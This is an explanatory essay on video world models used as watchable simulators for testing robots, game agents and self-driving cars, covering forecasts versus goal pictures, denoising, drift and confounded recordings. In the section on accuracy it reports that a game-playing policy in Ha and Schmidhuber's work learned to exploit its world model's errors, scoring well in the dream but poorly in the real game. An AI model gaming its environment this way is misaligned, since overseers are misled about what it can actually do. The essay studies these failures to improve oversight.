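# Video World Models as Simulators That People Can Watch

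## Two kinds of video an overseer can watch

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent would observe next, based on its observations so far and its actions. A video world model makes these predictions as video frames. Engineers use such models to test self-driving cars and robots without putting the machine on a road or in a kitchen, and some robots generate a short video of the predicted future while they act. In both cases, an overseer, a person who has to judge whether the agent is fit to act, can watch the video.

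### A robot arm, a cup and a box

Suppose a robot arm with a camera above its table is told to put a cup in a box. The part of its software that maps camera images to motor commands is the *policy*. A *rollout* is the full sequence of images and commands from one attempt, either on the real table or in a simulation.

Suppose engineers replace the table with a video world model and supply one photograph of the cup and the box. The policy receives the photograph and issues a command. The model then generates the next frame, in which the arm has moved as commanded, and the policy uses that frame to choose its next command. This repeating cycle is called a *closed loop*. Playing a fixed list of commands through the model would be simpler, but then the policy could not react to anything. In a closed loop, however, errors feed back. If the model draws the cup two centimetres too far to the left,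 the arm reaches too far left by the same amount, and later frames contain the mistake too.

Most such models use an encoder network to compress each image into a *latent*, a short list of numbers that people cannot read. The model predicts the next latent from the current one and the action, and a *decoder* turns latents back into pixels. An agent that plans in latents can skip decoding. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats decoding as optional, since its definition requires only that a model predict change in a form that can support decisions.

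Simulators are much older than video world models. In a conventional simulator, programmers specify shapes, masses and contact laws, and a physics engine computes what follows. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks for robotics. Someone has to prepare a digital copy of every object, at some expense, and the engines handle cloth and other soft materials badly. A video world model learns from recordings instead, so it can render a crumpled towel without anyone having modelled towels. But no law of motion constrains the picture, and Mei and colleagues report objects that appear, vanish or deform in physically impossible ways.

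### Footage from outside the agent and from inside it

In the first kind of video, a simulator generates footage of a separate policy acting inside it. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took Veo 2, a text-to-video model, and trained it further on robot recordings until it followed specified robot poses. They then ran versions of a Gemini Robotics policy inside it, and people watched each eight-second run and marked it a success or failure. If the simulator is accurate, such footage shows an overseer what the policy would do in that scene, but it doesn't directly show why.

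In the second kind, the agent makes the prediction itself. It may generate frames alongside its motor commands, as in world action models, which are robot policies built on a video model and trained to predict both future video and actions. Or it may compute only latents, which a decoder can turn into frames for a person to watch. Before moving, the robot with the cup would then show a short video of its gripper closing on the handle, lifting the cup and setting it down in the box. Because this video comes from the agent's own computation, it could give an overseer information about the agent's reasons that video from an outside simulator cannot.

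The two kinds of video differ in who uses the prediction. How the world model is connected to the agent matters less. In *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (2026), the agent is a model that reads images and text and can call a world model as a tool. It proposes a movement, receives a predicted view, and keeps or revises the movement after comparing that view with its current subgoal. Although the world model is a separate component, its frames belong with the agent's own predictions because the agent consults them.

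### Forecasts and pictures of the goal

An agent's own video may be a forecast or a goal picture, and the two can look exactly alike. A forecast shows what a given sequence of actions *a* will cause. It is a sample from *p*(*V* | *o*, *a*), the distribution of future videos *V* given the current observation *o* and those actions. A goal picture shows the task going well, and is a sample from *p*(*V* | *o*, *g*), which is conditioned on the instruction *g* instead of on actions.

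Suppose the robot is about to issue commands that close the gripper too early and knock the cup over. An accurate forecast from those commands shows the cup on its side. The goal picture shows the cup in the box whatever the commands are, because they are not among its inputs. An overseer who mistakes the goal picture for a forecast will approve the commands that knock the cup over.

Goal pictures are still useful for control. UniPi (2023) generates a video of the task from a text instruction and then, as Wang and colleagues describe, recovers actions from the video with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action leads from one frame to the next. The video therefore determines the robot's actions, but the arm may not be able to do what the video shows. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) cautions that a predicted video is not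 by itself a plan that a robot can execute. Instructions also specify motion loosely. According to *STORM* (2025), similar wordings are paired with vastly different movements in the training data, whereas an action is a precise vector of numbers.

Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, compare the two kinds of video for one robot. Their world action model, Cosmos3, generates a video and a batch of actions together. The video often showed the task completed when the actions failed to complete it, and they treat it as a goal-conditioned proposal rather than a forecast. To get a forecast, they gave the same actions as input to a separate world model, Ctrl-World. They then trained only the part of the robot's network that produces actions, using a reward that rose as the average squared pixel difference between the two videos fell. A further term rewarded forecasts whose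 final frame resembled a picture of the finished task.

The gap in this procedure is a disagreement between two learned models, either of which may be wrong. But in the trial on a real arm, mean success over four tasks rose from 43.4% before the training to 75.1% after it. So the gap carried usable information about failure, which an overseer who watched only the robot's own video would have missed.

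### A short history

The idea of pairing a controller with a learned model of its surroundings goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1990. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, with first making it work at scale from pixels. They recorded 10,000 rollouts of random play in a scenario from the shooting game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs. One network learned to compress each frame into a latent of 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next latent and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside the second network's predictions, which they called a dream. In the real game, the best version survived 1,092 time steps on average, above the 750 that counts as solving the task. The controller never received a picture during this training,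 and a decoder turned the predicted latents into pictures for human readers.

Dreamer and its successors made their predictions in latent states rather than video. As *DreamTest* (2026) explains, a Dreamer model generates a series of latent states from a sequence of actions, with no new observations, and the policy learns from these imagined episodes. Some related agents stopped reconstructing images altogether. For a while, then, progress in world models was moving away from anything a person could watch. Two reports in February 2024 described models that generated video instead. *Genie* (2024) presented an 11-billion-parameter model, trained on internet videos without action labels, that let a user act in a generated scene frame by frame. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) introduced Sora, which produced up to a minute of video from a text prompt, and called scaling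 such models a promising path towards "general purpose simulators of the physical world". The same report acknowledged that Sora got shattering glass wrong and that food did not always change when somebody ate it. It described no way to feed in a robot's commands.

That step came with action-conditioned models and interactive ones such as Genie 3, which *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) describes as running in real time. By 2026, Mei and colleagues had listed four uses in robotics: producing training data, standing in for the environment in reinforcement learning, evaluating policies, and planning. Testing trained agents has become a separate line of research. *DreamTest* adapts Dreamer's latent model to predict whether a trained agent would fail from a proposed starting configuration.

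### The case for watching

Nobody can tell from the 64 numbers of a latent that a fireball is coming, but almost anybody can tell from a video. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) builds a training method on this ability. Its only assumption about safety is that a person can recognise when a sequence contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one.

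The test was a game in which an agent collects apples on a platform with open edges. Paid contractors spent 160 hours moving about the platform and avoiding the edges, and a video world model learned from the recordings. A contractor then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the model and drawing a curve under each one with the mouse, high where things were going well and negative near an edge. A second network learned to predict these curves. To choose its moves, the agent sampled 128 futures from the world model and started on the one with the highest predicted score. Over the whole of training, the method produced between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe acts than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which has to fall off the platform to learn to avoid falling. Most of the remaining unsafe acts were the contractors' own slips while recording. The agent collected two of the three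 apples on average.

Generated footage also lets people search deliberately for problems. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that Rahtz and colleagues scaled up. It searches for the sequence τ that maximises *J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ), where *p*(τ) is the probability of the sequence according to the learned model and *J* measures how useful a human label would be. One version of *J* is high for sequences that the current reward model rates highly, which exposes cases where it rates bad behaviour as good. Another is high for sequences it rates lowest, which shows the user dangerous states without a real agent having to enter them. In a simple navigation task, the method learned to recognise every unsafe state and the resulting agent entered none, while agents from the comparison methods failed 75% of the time.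 The users in these experiments were simulated, however, and the evidence that real people can judge generated video comes from the apple game.

The appeal is more immediate with robots, because the hazards involve physical things such as knives and hands. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and simulated the policy's behavior from there. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated arm went for the block and touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. Watching the videos also showed why some attempts failed, which a success rate alone could not. When the instruction named an unfamiliar object, such as a pink brush, the arm often moved towards a familiar one, such as a banana.

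How useful the video is to an overseer depends on whether it is accurate, whether it shows what matters, and whether the agent acts on it.

A video's smoothness is poor evidence that it is accurate. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish temporal coherence, where neighbouring frames fit together, from world consistency, where some possible course of events would produce the whole video. If a cup passes behind a box and comes out as a different cup, every pair of neighbouring frames can still be coherent. Ha and Schmidhuber had a worse problem, because their policy learned to exploit the model's errors. When they turned down the randomness in the simulated game, the monsters never fired, and the policy survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps. In the real game it survived 193, slightly fewer than an agent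 pressing buttons at random.

Coverage depends partly on where the camera points and partly on which futures anyone generates. Wu and colleagues call video a partial and lossy trace of the world, since different states of the world can produce the same frames, as when a full cup and an empty one look identical from the side. In the search by Reddy and colleagues, a high weight λ keeps the generated futures close to ordinary behaviour, while a weight of zero can produce sequences that the user cannot make sense of. The more unusual a danger is, the less data the model has to predict it from. Rahtz and colleagues report a somewhat reassuring result: after they removed every unsafe recording from the training data, the finished agent was not significantly less safe, presumably because people had already marked the approach to the edge as bad. Marking the approach works for dangers that people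 can see coming.

A policy running in an outside simulator almost certainly acts on the footage, because it has no other camera images to act on. But it is uncertain whether an agent acts on its own video predictions. For example, a robot can generate a video of a cup landing safely in a box and compute its motor commands from something else.

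## How a video model turns actions into frames

An outside simulator and a robot that predicts its own future generate video in much the same way. In both, the model turns random noise into the latent of a new frame, guided by the earlier frames and the actions.

### From a command to a frame

Google DeepMind's Genie 2 (Parker-Holder, Ball et al., 2024) turns a single image into a playable 3D scene. An autoencoder (an encoder and a decoder trained as a pair) compresses each frame to a latent. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next latent from the past latents and the player's latest key press or mouse movement. The decoder turns that latent into a picture, and the player responds to it. During training, a mask hides later frames from the transformer so that it cannot copy the frame it is meant to predict.

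Robot models often generate several frames per pass. Ctrl-World, which Qiao and colleagues used for their forecasts, takes the latents of six recent frames, the arm's pose in each, and the next five target poses. It then generates five frames at once for each of three cameras, two overlooking the scene and one on the wrist (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026, *Persistent Robot World Models*). The policy therefore receives new images only after every fifth frame, so if the cup slips in the second frame, the commands for the remaining three are already fixed.

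The whole rollout has a probability that factorises into one pair of terms per pass:

*p*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ, *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ | *o*₀, *g*) = ∏ₖ π(*a*ₖ | *o*ₖ, *g*) · *W*(*o*ₖ₊₁ | *h*ₖ, *a*ₖ)

*o*₀ is the opening image, *g* the instruction, and *n* the number of passes. The product runs over *k* from 0 to *n* − 1. In pass *k*, *o*ₖ is the observation the policy receives, *a*ₖ is the action or batch of actions it issues, and π is the policy's probability of issuing *a*ₖ. *W* is the world model's probability for the next observation, given the actions and the recent history *h*ₖ. For a real trial, the π terms are the same, but the actual world's probabilities replace *W*. The instruction *g* appears only in the policy's term, so the world model does not receive the policy's goal.

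### Removing the noise

*W* is a network that removes noise. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering*, both train it by flow matching, which works as follows. Take the latent *z* of a real future clip and some random noise ε of the same size, and mix them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

*z*(τ) = (1 − τ)*z* + τε

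At τ = 0 the mixture is the clean clip, and at τ = 1 it is pure noise. The network *v* receives the mixture, the value of τ, the history *h* and the actions *a*, and has to predict the direction from the clip to the noise. Training minimises

*L* = E ‖*v*(*z*(τ), τ, *h*, *a*) − (ε − *z*)‖²

where E is the average over training clips, noise samples and values of τ, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of squared differences.

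Suppose one number in the latent is 2, the noise there is −1, and τ is 0.5. The mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −1 − 2 = −3. Going back from τ = 0.5 to τ = 0 means subtracting 0.5 × (−3) from 0.5, which gives the original value, 2. To generate a new clip, the model starts from pure noise at τ = 1 and works back to 0 in a series of smaller steps, with the network predicting a new direction at each step. Some diffusion models, such as Ctrl-World, predict the clean latent instead of a direction. The two are interchangeable in the notation above, since *z* = *z*(τ) − τ*v* when the prediction is correct.

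With the same history and commands, different starting noise can produce a different future. A cup pushed near the edge of the table may fall in one video and stay on the table in another, so an overseer who watches one video sees only one sample from the model's distribution.

### Key presses, poses, pictures and codes

Key presses are the simplest action signal, and they carry little information, so the model has to infer what a key applies to. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that an arrow key should move the robot in the scene but not the trees or clouds. Arrow keys are enough for a game, but they can't specify how far a gripper should close.

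For robots, engineers more often supply poses. Ctrl-World receives seven numbers per frame, which give the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper. The numbers are precise, but the network must learn from recordings how each pose looks from each camera, and another robot may need different numbers for the same movement.

Kim and colleagues do that task outside the network. They run the commands through the robot's own controller to get the motion the arm would make if it touched nothing. They then render a 3D model of the arm making this motion, as seen from the camera's position, and feed the video to the world model along with depth maps of the hand and the scene. The world model only has to predict how the arm's surroundings respond and how contact alters the arm's motion.

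They compared this with supplying the same motion as numbers, and measured pixel accuracy using PSNR, where a 3-decibel increase means half the squared error. PSNR rose from 18.6 to 21.9 decibels on DROID, a large collection of robot-arm recordings, and from 17.7 to 24.6 on simulated recordings of a humanoid.

A video can match most pixels and still get the outcome wrong, so an automatic judge also watched generated clips and decided whether the task had succeeded. On 100 simulated runs, half of them successes, the judge was right 66% of the time for clips generated from the rendered arm and 49% for clips generated from the numbers, which is no better than chance. The gap was smaller on the humanoid, at 75.0% against 70.6%. The judge also leaned towards predicting failure, so not all of its mistakes come from the video.

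Kim and colleagues had a good reason to render the free-air motion instead of the positions that the robot's sensors logged during the recording. A gripper that closes on a cup stops at the cup's width, while one that misses closes completely, so the logged positions reveal whether the grasp worked, which is what the model is supposed to predict. A model given these positions would do well on old recordings but would not have them when an overseer asked about a new action.

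All of these methods need recordings labelled with actions, but most video on the internet has no such labels. The original Genie learned latent actions from unlabelled video instead. One network compares successive frames and summarises the change as a short code, and another predicts the later frame from the earlier ones and the code. The code is too small to hold a picture, so it tends to capture what the earlier frames don't determine, such as whether a character jumps. After training, a player chooses codes instead of pressing keys. Kim and colleagues object that such codes hide the robot's geometry behind a learned abstraction. Testing a policy is also harder because someone has to build a way to translate its motor commands into codes, and a bad translation would produce a video of an action that the policy never chose.

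### Models that barely respond to the action

Even when a video model receives the right actions, the frames it generates may hardly depend on them. *Learning What Actions Change* warns that this can happen when a model is trained only to reconstruct recordings, even if its output looks realistic. This is a serious fault in a simulator, because a small change in a robot's reach can determine whether its gripper grasps an object, misses it or pushes it away.

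The training loss probably contributes. When τ is small, the mixture still shows roughly where the cup went, so the network can clean up the picture without using the action.

Genie 2 counters this during generation, with a technique called classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, the network makes one prediction with the action and one without it, and the model exaggerates the difference:

*v*(guided) = *v*(without) + *w* · [*v*(with) − *v*(without)]

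with a weight *w* greater than 1. Guidance can strengthen a response that the network has learned, but if the two predictions are equal there is nothing to strengthen.

*Learning What Actions Change* alters the training instead. A robot plays freely with objects while the researchers add random disturbances of known size to its commands. Over many recordings, for example, objects travel farther when the pushes are stronger. An additional loss compares how strongly features of the video vary with the disturbance in recorded and generated videos, and penalises any difference. In the simplest case, a feature changes by β per unit of disturbance in the recordings and by *b* in the generated videos, and the penalty is proportional to (β − *b*)². This loss catches a model that moves a cup left whenever the real cup moves right. Comparing average pictures could miss that error, because the averages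 over all the pushes could agree.

With the added loss, the correlation between a policy's success rate in the model and its success rate on the real robot rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for one model on a DROID-type arm. For a different model and a simulated arm, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.33, which was still too low for the model to be useful.

### Drift

In training, Ctrl-World gets six real frames as history and predicts the next five. In use, after two passes, its history consists entirely of frames it generated. It then has to continue from flawed frames, which its training never included. Researchers call this problem *exposure bias*. Bardhan and colleagues show a bowl dissolving into a shapeless blob within seconds, and arms straying from the commanded path. They argue that more recordings would not help, because real recordings never contain the model's own mistakes.

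A simple calculation shows how much depends on the way the model handles a flawed history. Suppose each pass adds an error of size δ and multiplies the error already present by a factor *c*. After *n* passes the total is

δ(1 + *c* + *c*² + … + *c*ⁿ⁻¹)

If *c* = 1, the error after 14 passes is 14δ. If *c* = 1.2, it is about 59δ. If *c* = 0.8, each pass corrects a fifth of the error in its history, and the total never exceeds 5δ however long the video runs. Real errors are not single numbers, but the calculation suggests that a model that makes slightly worse frames but corrects its errors could stay accurate for longer than one that makes better frames but amplifies its errors.

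Bardhan and colleagues try to teach that habit by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and a score determines which of them to encourage. They start Ctrl-World from a single real observation and let it generate up to nine batches of frames, so that its own errors fill the history. From that point it generates 16 alternative continuations for the same commands. They score each continuation by its visual similarity to what the real cameras recorded, and then update the model with the loss

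*L* = E [ *r*‖(1 − β)*y*′ + β*y* − *x*‖² + (1 − *r*)‖(1 + β)*y*′ − β*y* − *x*‖² ]

Here *x* is a generated continuation, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is its score relative to the others. The output *y* is the current network's attempt to recover *x* from a noised copy, and *y*′ is the same attempt by an older, slowly changing version of the network. The number β, unrelated to the β of the previous method, sets the strength of the update. When *r* is 1, only the first term counts, and it pulls *y* towards *x*; when *r* is 0, only the second counts, and it pushes *y* away from *x* because *y* has a minus sign there.

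Training took two days on eight Nvidia H200 processors. The new version was closer than the original to the real footage in roughly 98% of paired comparisons on rollouts of about 11 seconds. People who saw both versions beside the real video preferred the new one 174 times out of 217.

Much of the gain may come just from training on flawed histories. Bardhan and colleagues also trained a version on its own output to reproduce the real continuation, without ranking alternatives. On the wrist camera, this version reached a PSNR of 20.17 decibels, compared with 20.40 for the full method.

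The repaired model still gets worse as the video gets longer. Its score rewards visual similarity and contains no physical constraint, so impossible motion remains a separate problem. The correlation between success rates in the model and real ones rose only slightly, from 0.796 to 0.822, over three tasks and three policies. One likely gap is that the commands in this training came from recordings. If the model puts a cup in the wrong place, a policy will reach for the wrong spot, and there is no recording of what would have happened next to score the model against.

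### Forgetting, and Genie 3 counted in frames

Even a model whose every frame was flawless would lose track of objects that had left its history. If the cup stays behind the box for longer than the six frames that Ctrl-World keeps, nothing in the model's input shows that there was ever a cup. Whatever comes out from behind the box is then a guess, and it looks convincing because the model draws it as sharply as objects still in its history. Parker-Holder and colleagues present Genie 2's ability to generate new, plausible content as a strength, which it is in a game, where any plausible scenery behind the next hill will do.

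Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model generates 24 frames a second at 720p, keeps its scenes largely consistent for a few minutes, and has a visual memory that reaches back as far as one minute. In a demonstration described in heise online's *Genie 3*, a character paints on a wall and turns away, and the paint is still there when she looks back. Genie 3 does this without the explicit 3D model of the scene that other methods store. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe its consistency as an emergent capability, meaning that nobody built it in separately.

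At 24 frames a second, the model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. A 720p frame is normally 1280 by 720, or 921,600 pixels. One minute of memory is 1,440 frames. If "a few minutes" means three, a full session is 4,320 frames, and by the end the model's memory no longer covers the first two thirds.

Suppose a player puts a cup in a cupboard 20 seconds into the session, at frame 480, and shuts the door. The last frame showing the cup drops out of the model's memory at frame 1,920, 80 seconds in. If the player opens the cupboard at two minutes, frame 2,880, the model has to invent the contents, though it may correctly show a cup because cupboards often contain them.

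Because a session contains so many frames, the model must rarely make a lasting mistake in any one of them. If mistakes occur independently, a three-minute session has an even chance of containing none when the chance of a lasting mistake in each frame is about 1 in 6,200.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter list several of Genie 3's limitations. An agent can directly perform only a limited range of actions. A typed request can change the weather or add an object, but the agent does not make these changes itself. The model has trouble with several independent agents in one scene, and it does not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Legible writing often appears only when the opening description supplies it, and sessions last minutes instead of hours. These are substantial gaps for safety testing. A warehouse robot, for example, works among other moving agents and has to read labels. Specialised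 versions may close some of these gaps. Waymo has built a driving simulator on Genie 3, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

### SIMA inside Genie worlds

DeepMind has also put SIMA, its agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, into these scenes. For one test in Genie 2, the team generated a picture of a forest with two houses, one with a red door and one with a blue door, and told SIMA to open each door in turn. SIMA controlled the character with keyboard and mouse commands, and Genie 2 generated the frames. The team also tested Genie 2 by telling SIMA to turn around or go behind a house, so that the model had to generate scenery that the opening picture did not show.

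The runs in Genie 3 had the same structure. The team gave SIMA a set of goals in each world, and SIMA pursued them by sending movement commands. Parker-Holder and Fruchter stress that Genie 3 receives only SIMA's actions, not its goals. The footage therefore shows what Genie 3 predicts will follow from those actions, rather than an image of the goal.

These runs show that an agent built for ordinary games can act in a generated world. They are weak evidence of how well it would do elsewhere, because both announcements show selected examples and give no success rates. The forest with the two houses also exists only in the generated world, so nobody can repeat the trial in an original version of it.

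### Genie 4 and the captioned robot

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, Genie 3. That would put Genie 3 at one minute, which matches the published length of its visual memory but is shorter than the few minutes of consistency DeepMind claimed for it. The doubling therefore probably refers to memory. At Genie 3's frame rate, a two-minute memory would span 2,880 frames, long enough for the model to remember the cup in the cupboard.

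Other limits have hardly changed. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* still puts the longest continuous session at a few minutes, and repeats the earlier warnings about multiple agents, real places and text. It adds that details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in long sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves through a scene. The Free Press Journal's list of competitors includes Runway's GWM Worlds 2, which also responds to user input and generates sound, and Alibaba's Happy Oyster.

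The larger change is that other models now guide what happens in the scene. According to SMARTmania's *Genie 4*, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the generated frames, breaks a requested event into steps, checks whether each step has happened, and revises the plan when a user intervenes. DeepMind is trying a related arrangement for robotics, in which another model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a detailed plan for a task and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders the robot. In one demonstration, a simulated humanoid plays draughts.

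Such a video can be an unreliable test of the robot because its captions state what is supposed to happen. If a caption reads "pick up the piece", the model may show the piece leaving the board even if the real robot's fingers would slip off it. Kim and colleagues guard against this in their own model by using text that describes the scene but leaves out the intended action and its outcome.

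## Generated camera and lidar scenes for testing self-driving cars

Engineers who simulate driving, like the team that captions Genie 4's robot, give the video model more than the policy's actions. They also supply lane lines, traffic signals and boxes that mark where other vehicles are. Waymo, Wayve and Nvidia have built simulators that differ a good deal in how much the engineers specify and how much the model fills in.

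### What the simulator has to produce

A self-driving car has several cameras, often with overlapping views. In a generated scene, a cyclist who leaves the left edge of the front camera's picture has to appear in the left camera's picture at the right moment, at the right size and in the same jacket. Many cars also carry lidar, which measures distances from the reflections of laser pulses. If the cameras show the cyclist ten metres ahead and the lidar shows an empty road, the driving policy receives contradictory inputs that real sensors would seldom produce, and engineers learn little about real driving from its reaction.

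Other road users also have to react to the car under test. If that car brakes harder than the original driver did, the driver behind should brake too. A simulator that only replays the recording runs the car behind into the test car and counts a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, which operates robotaxis, trained its version of Genie 3 to generate lidar as well as camera images. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes three ways to control the scenes. Engineers can use driving actions to send the car along its recorded route or a new one. They can use the scene layout to set the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. They can use text to change the weather or the time of day, or to request an entire scene, such as an encounter with an elephant.

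A layout can specify exactly where a van should be, and a person can then check the generated images against the layout. Text is less precise, because if a prompt only asks for fog, the model determines the visibility. A driving policy that stops in time when visibility is 80 metres may not when it is 40.

The model also converts ordinary dashcam or phone footage into a simulation of what Waymo's own cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo claims the highest degree of realism for these scenes because they start from real footage. That claim is reasonable for the part of the road that the camera recorded. But a single forward camera doesn't measure distances or record what is beside or behind the car, so the model has to infer the lidar points and generate the missing views without footage of them.

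Waymo doesn't say how the model keeps track of a vehicle that has gone out of view, or whether a separate program stores the vehicle's position. An engineer can inspect the input layout and the generated images and lidar points.

### GAIA-2 and GAIA-3

Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, has published more about its model's design. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates up to five matching camera views. The model receives each camera's position, lens and distortion, so it can adapt to different vehicles.

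The car's action consists of its speed and the curvature of its path, which is one divided by the radius of the bend. Curvatures range from 0.0001 to 0.1 per metre, so on an ordinary scale gentle bends would almost vanish. Russell and colleagues therefore convert each curvature *y* to

sign(*y*) · log(1 + 1000|*y*|) / log(1 + 1000 · 0.1)

A bend with a one-kilometre radius has a curvature of 0.001. A linear scale from 0 to 1 would map that to 0.01, but the formula maps it to 0.15, which is easier for the network to distinguish from a straight road.

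Engineers can also specify the country, the weather, the lanes, the traffic lights and a 3D box for each nearby road user. During training, Russell and colleagues hide some properties of the boxes and leave out some boxes entirely, so an engineer can later give a car's position without its orientation and let the model choose a plausible one. The training videos still show the vehicles whose boxes are missing, so the model presumably learns that a street can contain vehicles that have no box. The boxes also aren't linked from frame to frame, so the model has to infer whether boxes in different frames belong to the same car. An overseer therefore can't treat the list of boxes as a full record of the scene.

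Wayve presents the successor, GAIA-3, as a tool for evaluating driving systems as well as generating scenes. EVMagz reports that it is meant to produce safety-critical "what-if" scenarios, work across different vehicles, and test whether a driving policy still works when only the scene's appearance changes.

### OmniDreams and AlpaSim

Nvidia's open-source simulator, AlpaSim, coordinates the traffic and physics, while OmniDreams, a video world model, generates the camera images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the driving policy sends AlpaSim its planned path, and AlpaSim moves the car and the other road users. A renderer then draws the new state from each camera's position as a simple diagram, with lines for lanes and blocks for vehicles. OmniDreams turns the diagrams into realistic frames, guided by recent frames, the opening image and a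 text description of the conditions. The policy receives the frames and plans again.

To keep four cameras consistent, OmniDreams has to relate their frames to one another. Its working memory holds eight latent frames per camera, or 32 in all. It relates frames over time within each camera (4 × 8 × 8 = 256 pairings) and across cameras at each moment (8 × 4 × 4 = 128), for a total of 384 pairings. Relating every frame to every other would take 32 × 32 = 1,024.

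Eight latent frames cover only about one second of video. If a van disappears behind a lorry for three seconds, AlpaSim still tracks its position, so the van reappears at the right place and time, whereas a purely visual model can lose a hidden object such as a cup. The van's colour may change, however, because the diagram shows it only as a block. Similarly, AlpaSim tracks a pedestrian's position, but the video model generates the movement of the legs.

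Explicit state also allows automatic checks. Basant and colleagues ran a standard lane detector on the generated frames and compared the lanes it found with the lanes they had specified. The match scored 0.828 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented lanes, and 0.813 with the faster decoder they use for real-time simulation.

These checks miss objects that have no block in the diagram. When Basant and colleagues added an unusual object to the opening image but not to the diagram, the two conflicted and the video often contained artefacts. They trained a variant with some of the blocks for moving objects removed, and it continued such objects plausibly in the video. But AlpaSim has no position for an object without a block and presumably cannot register a collision with it, so somebody has to watch the video to spot one.

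Another limit is that the policy, as with Ctrl-World, has to wait for a whole batch of frames before it can respond. In the four-camera version a batch is 16 frames, or 533 milliseconds of driving, and the traffic can't change course in that time either. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 7.4 metres before the policy can respond to a child who steps out in the first frame.

Explicit traffic can also be unrealistic. Nvidia's driving policy Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision in 6.9% of 574 scenes in AlpaSim, and rear collisions accounted for 5.3 percentage points of that. These runs used NuRec, Nvidia's older image generator, so OmniDreams didn't cause the collisions. If the cars behind followed recorded paths, real drivers in their place might have avoided some of the rear collisions.

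### What if the car had braked

An engineer can use the model to see what might have happened if a car had braked at a junction instead of driving through. The engineer replays the recording up to the junction, replaces the rest of the car's path with one that slows down, and has the model generate everything that follows. Waymo gives the opposite example of checking whether its car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

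NuRec handles such changes by building a 3D scene from the recorded images and rendering it from new positions. This works well near the recorded route, but farther away the view includes surfaces that no camera recorded, and the picture blurs or breaks up. Basant and colleagues found NuRec and OmniDreams about equally realistic near the route, but OmniDreams far more stable away from it. Their measure compares the general look of generated and real footage, so footage with a realistic wall in the wrong place could still score well.

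Recordings of competent driving are a poor guide to the results of bad driving because they include few collisions or departures from the road, as Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReSim*. When the researchers gave Vista, an earlier driving model, a path that left the road, it failed to follow the steering command. An overseer watching the video it generated would mistake a dangerous action for a safe one.

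Recorded actions also carry information about what the driver could see. Suppose that on one approach in 100, a child is visible to the driver but not to the camera. The driver always brakes for the child, and also brakes on one in 100 of the other approaches. In 10,000 approaches, the driver brakes 100 times for a child and 99 times without one. A model trained on these recordings would show a child about half the time when an engineer tells the car to brake. It should show a child in only one of 100 such tests, because braking doesn't affect whether a child is there.

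With *u* for whatever the camera missed, the recordings teach the model

*p*(*V* | *o*, *a*) = Σᵤ *p*(*V* | *o*, *a*, *u*) · *p*(*u* | *o*, *a*)

while the test needs

Σᵤ *p*(*V* | *o*, *a*, *u*) · *p*(*u* | *o*)

The two are equal if the action reveals nothing about *u*, as when somebody chooses actions at random.

### Adding bad driving to the data

Yang and colleagues generate examples of reckless driving in CARLA, a conventional driving simulator. A competent program drives for one second, then a second program takes over for four seconds. The second program swerves, forces a lane change, or switches off the brakes and accelerates into the car ahead, with details such as speed and steering angle chosen at random. About half of the 88,000 CARLA clips show hazardous driving. The researchers combine the CARLA clips with 85,000 real clips that have recorded actions and four million clips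 from online driving videos.

The training also raises the share of heavily noised clips from half to two thirds, because the network learns little about motion from lightly noised ones.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the model, ReSim, follows commands by estimating the car's path from each generated video and measuring its distance from the commanded path. On 540 samples from a dataset the model was not trained on, the error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them. Even real footage had an error of 0.58, because the path estimates are imperfect. The CARLA clips reduced the error, but by less than ReSim's other differences from Vista did.

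Those commands all came from competent drivers. Reckless commands have no real recordings to compare with, so 15 people judged videos from the three models. They preferred ReSim for both realism and how closely the car followed the path. Viewers can notice when a car ignores the steering, but their judgements are weaker evidence of what would really happen after it leaves the road.

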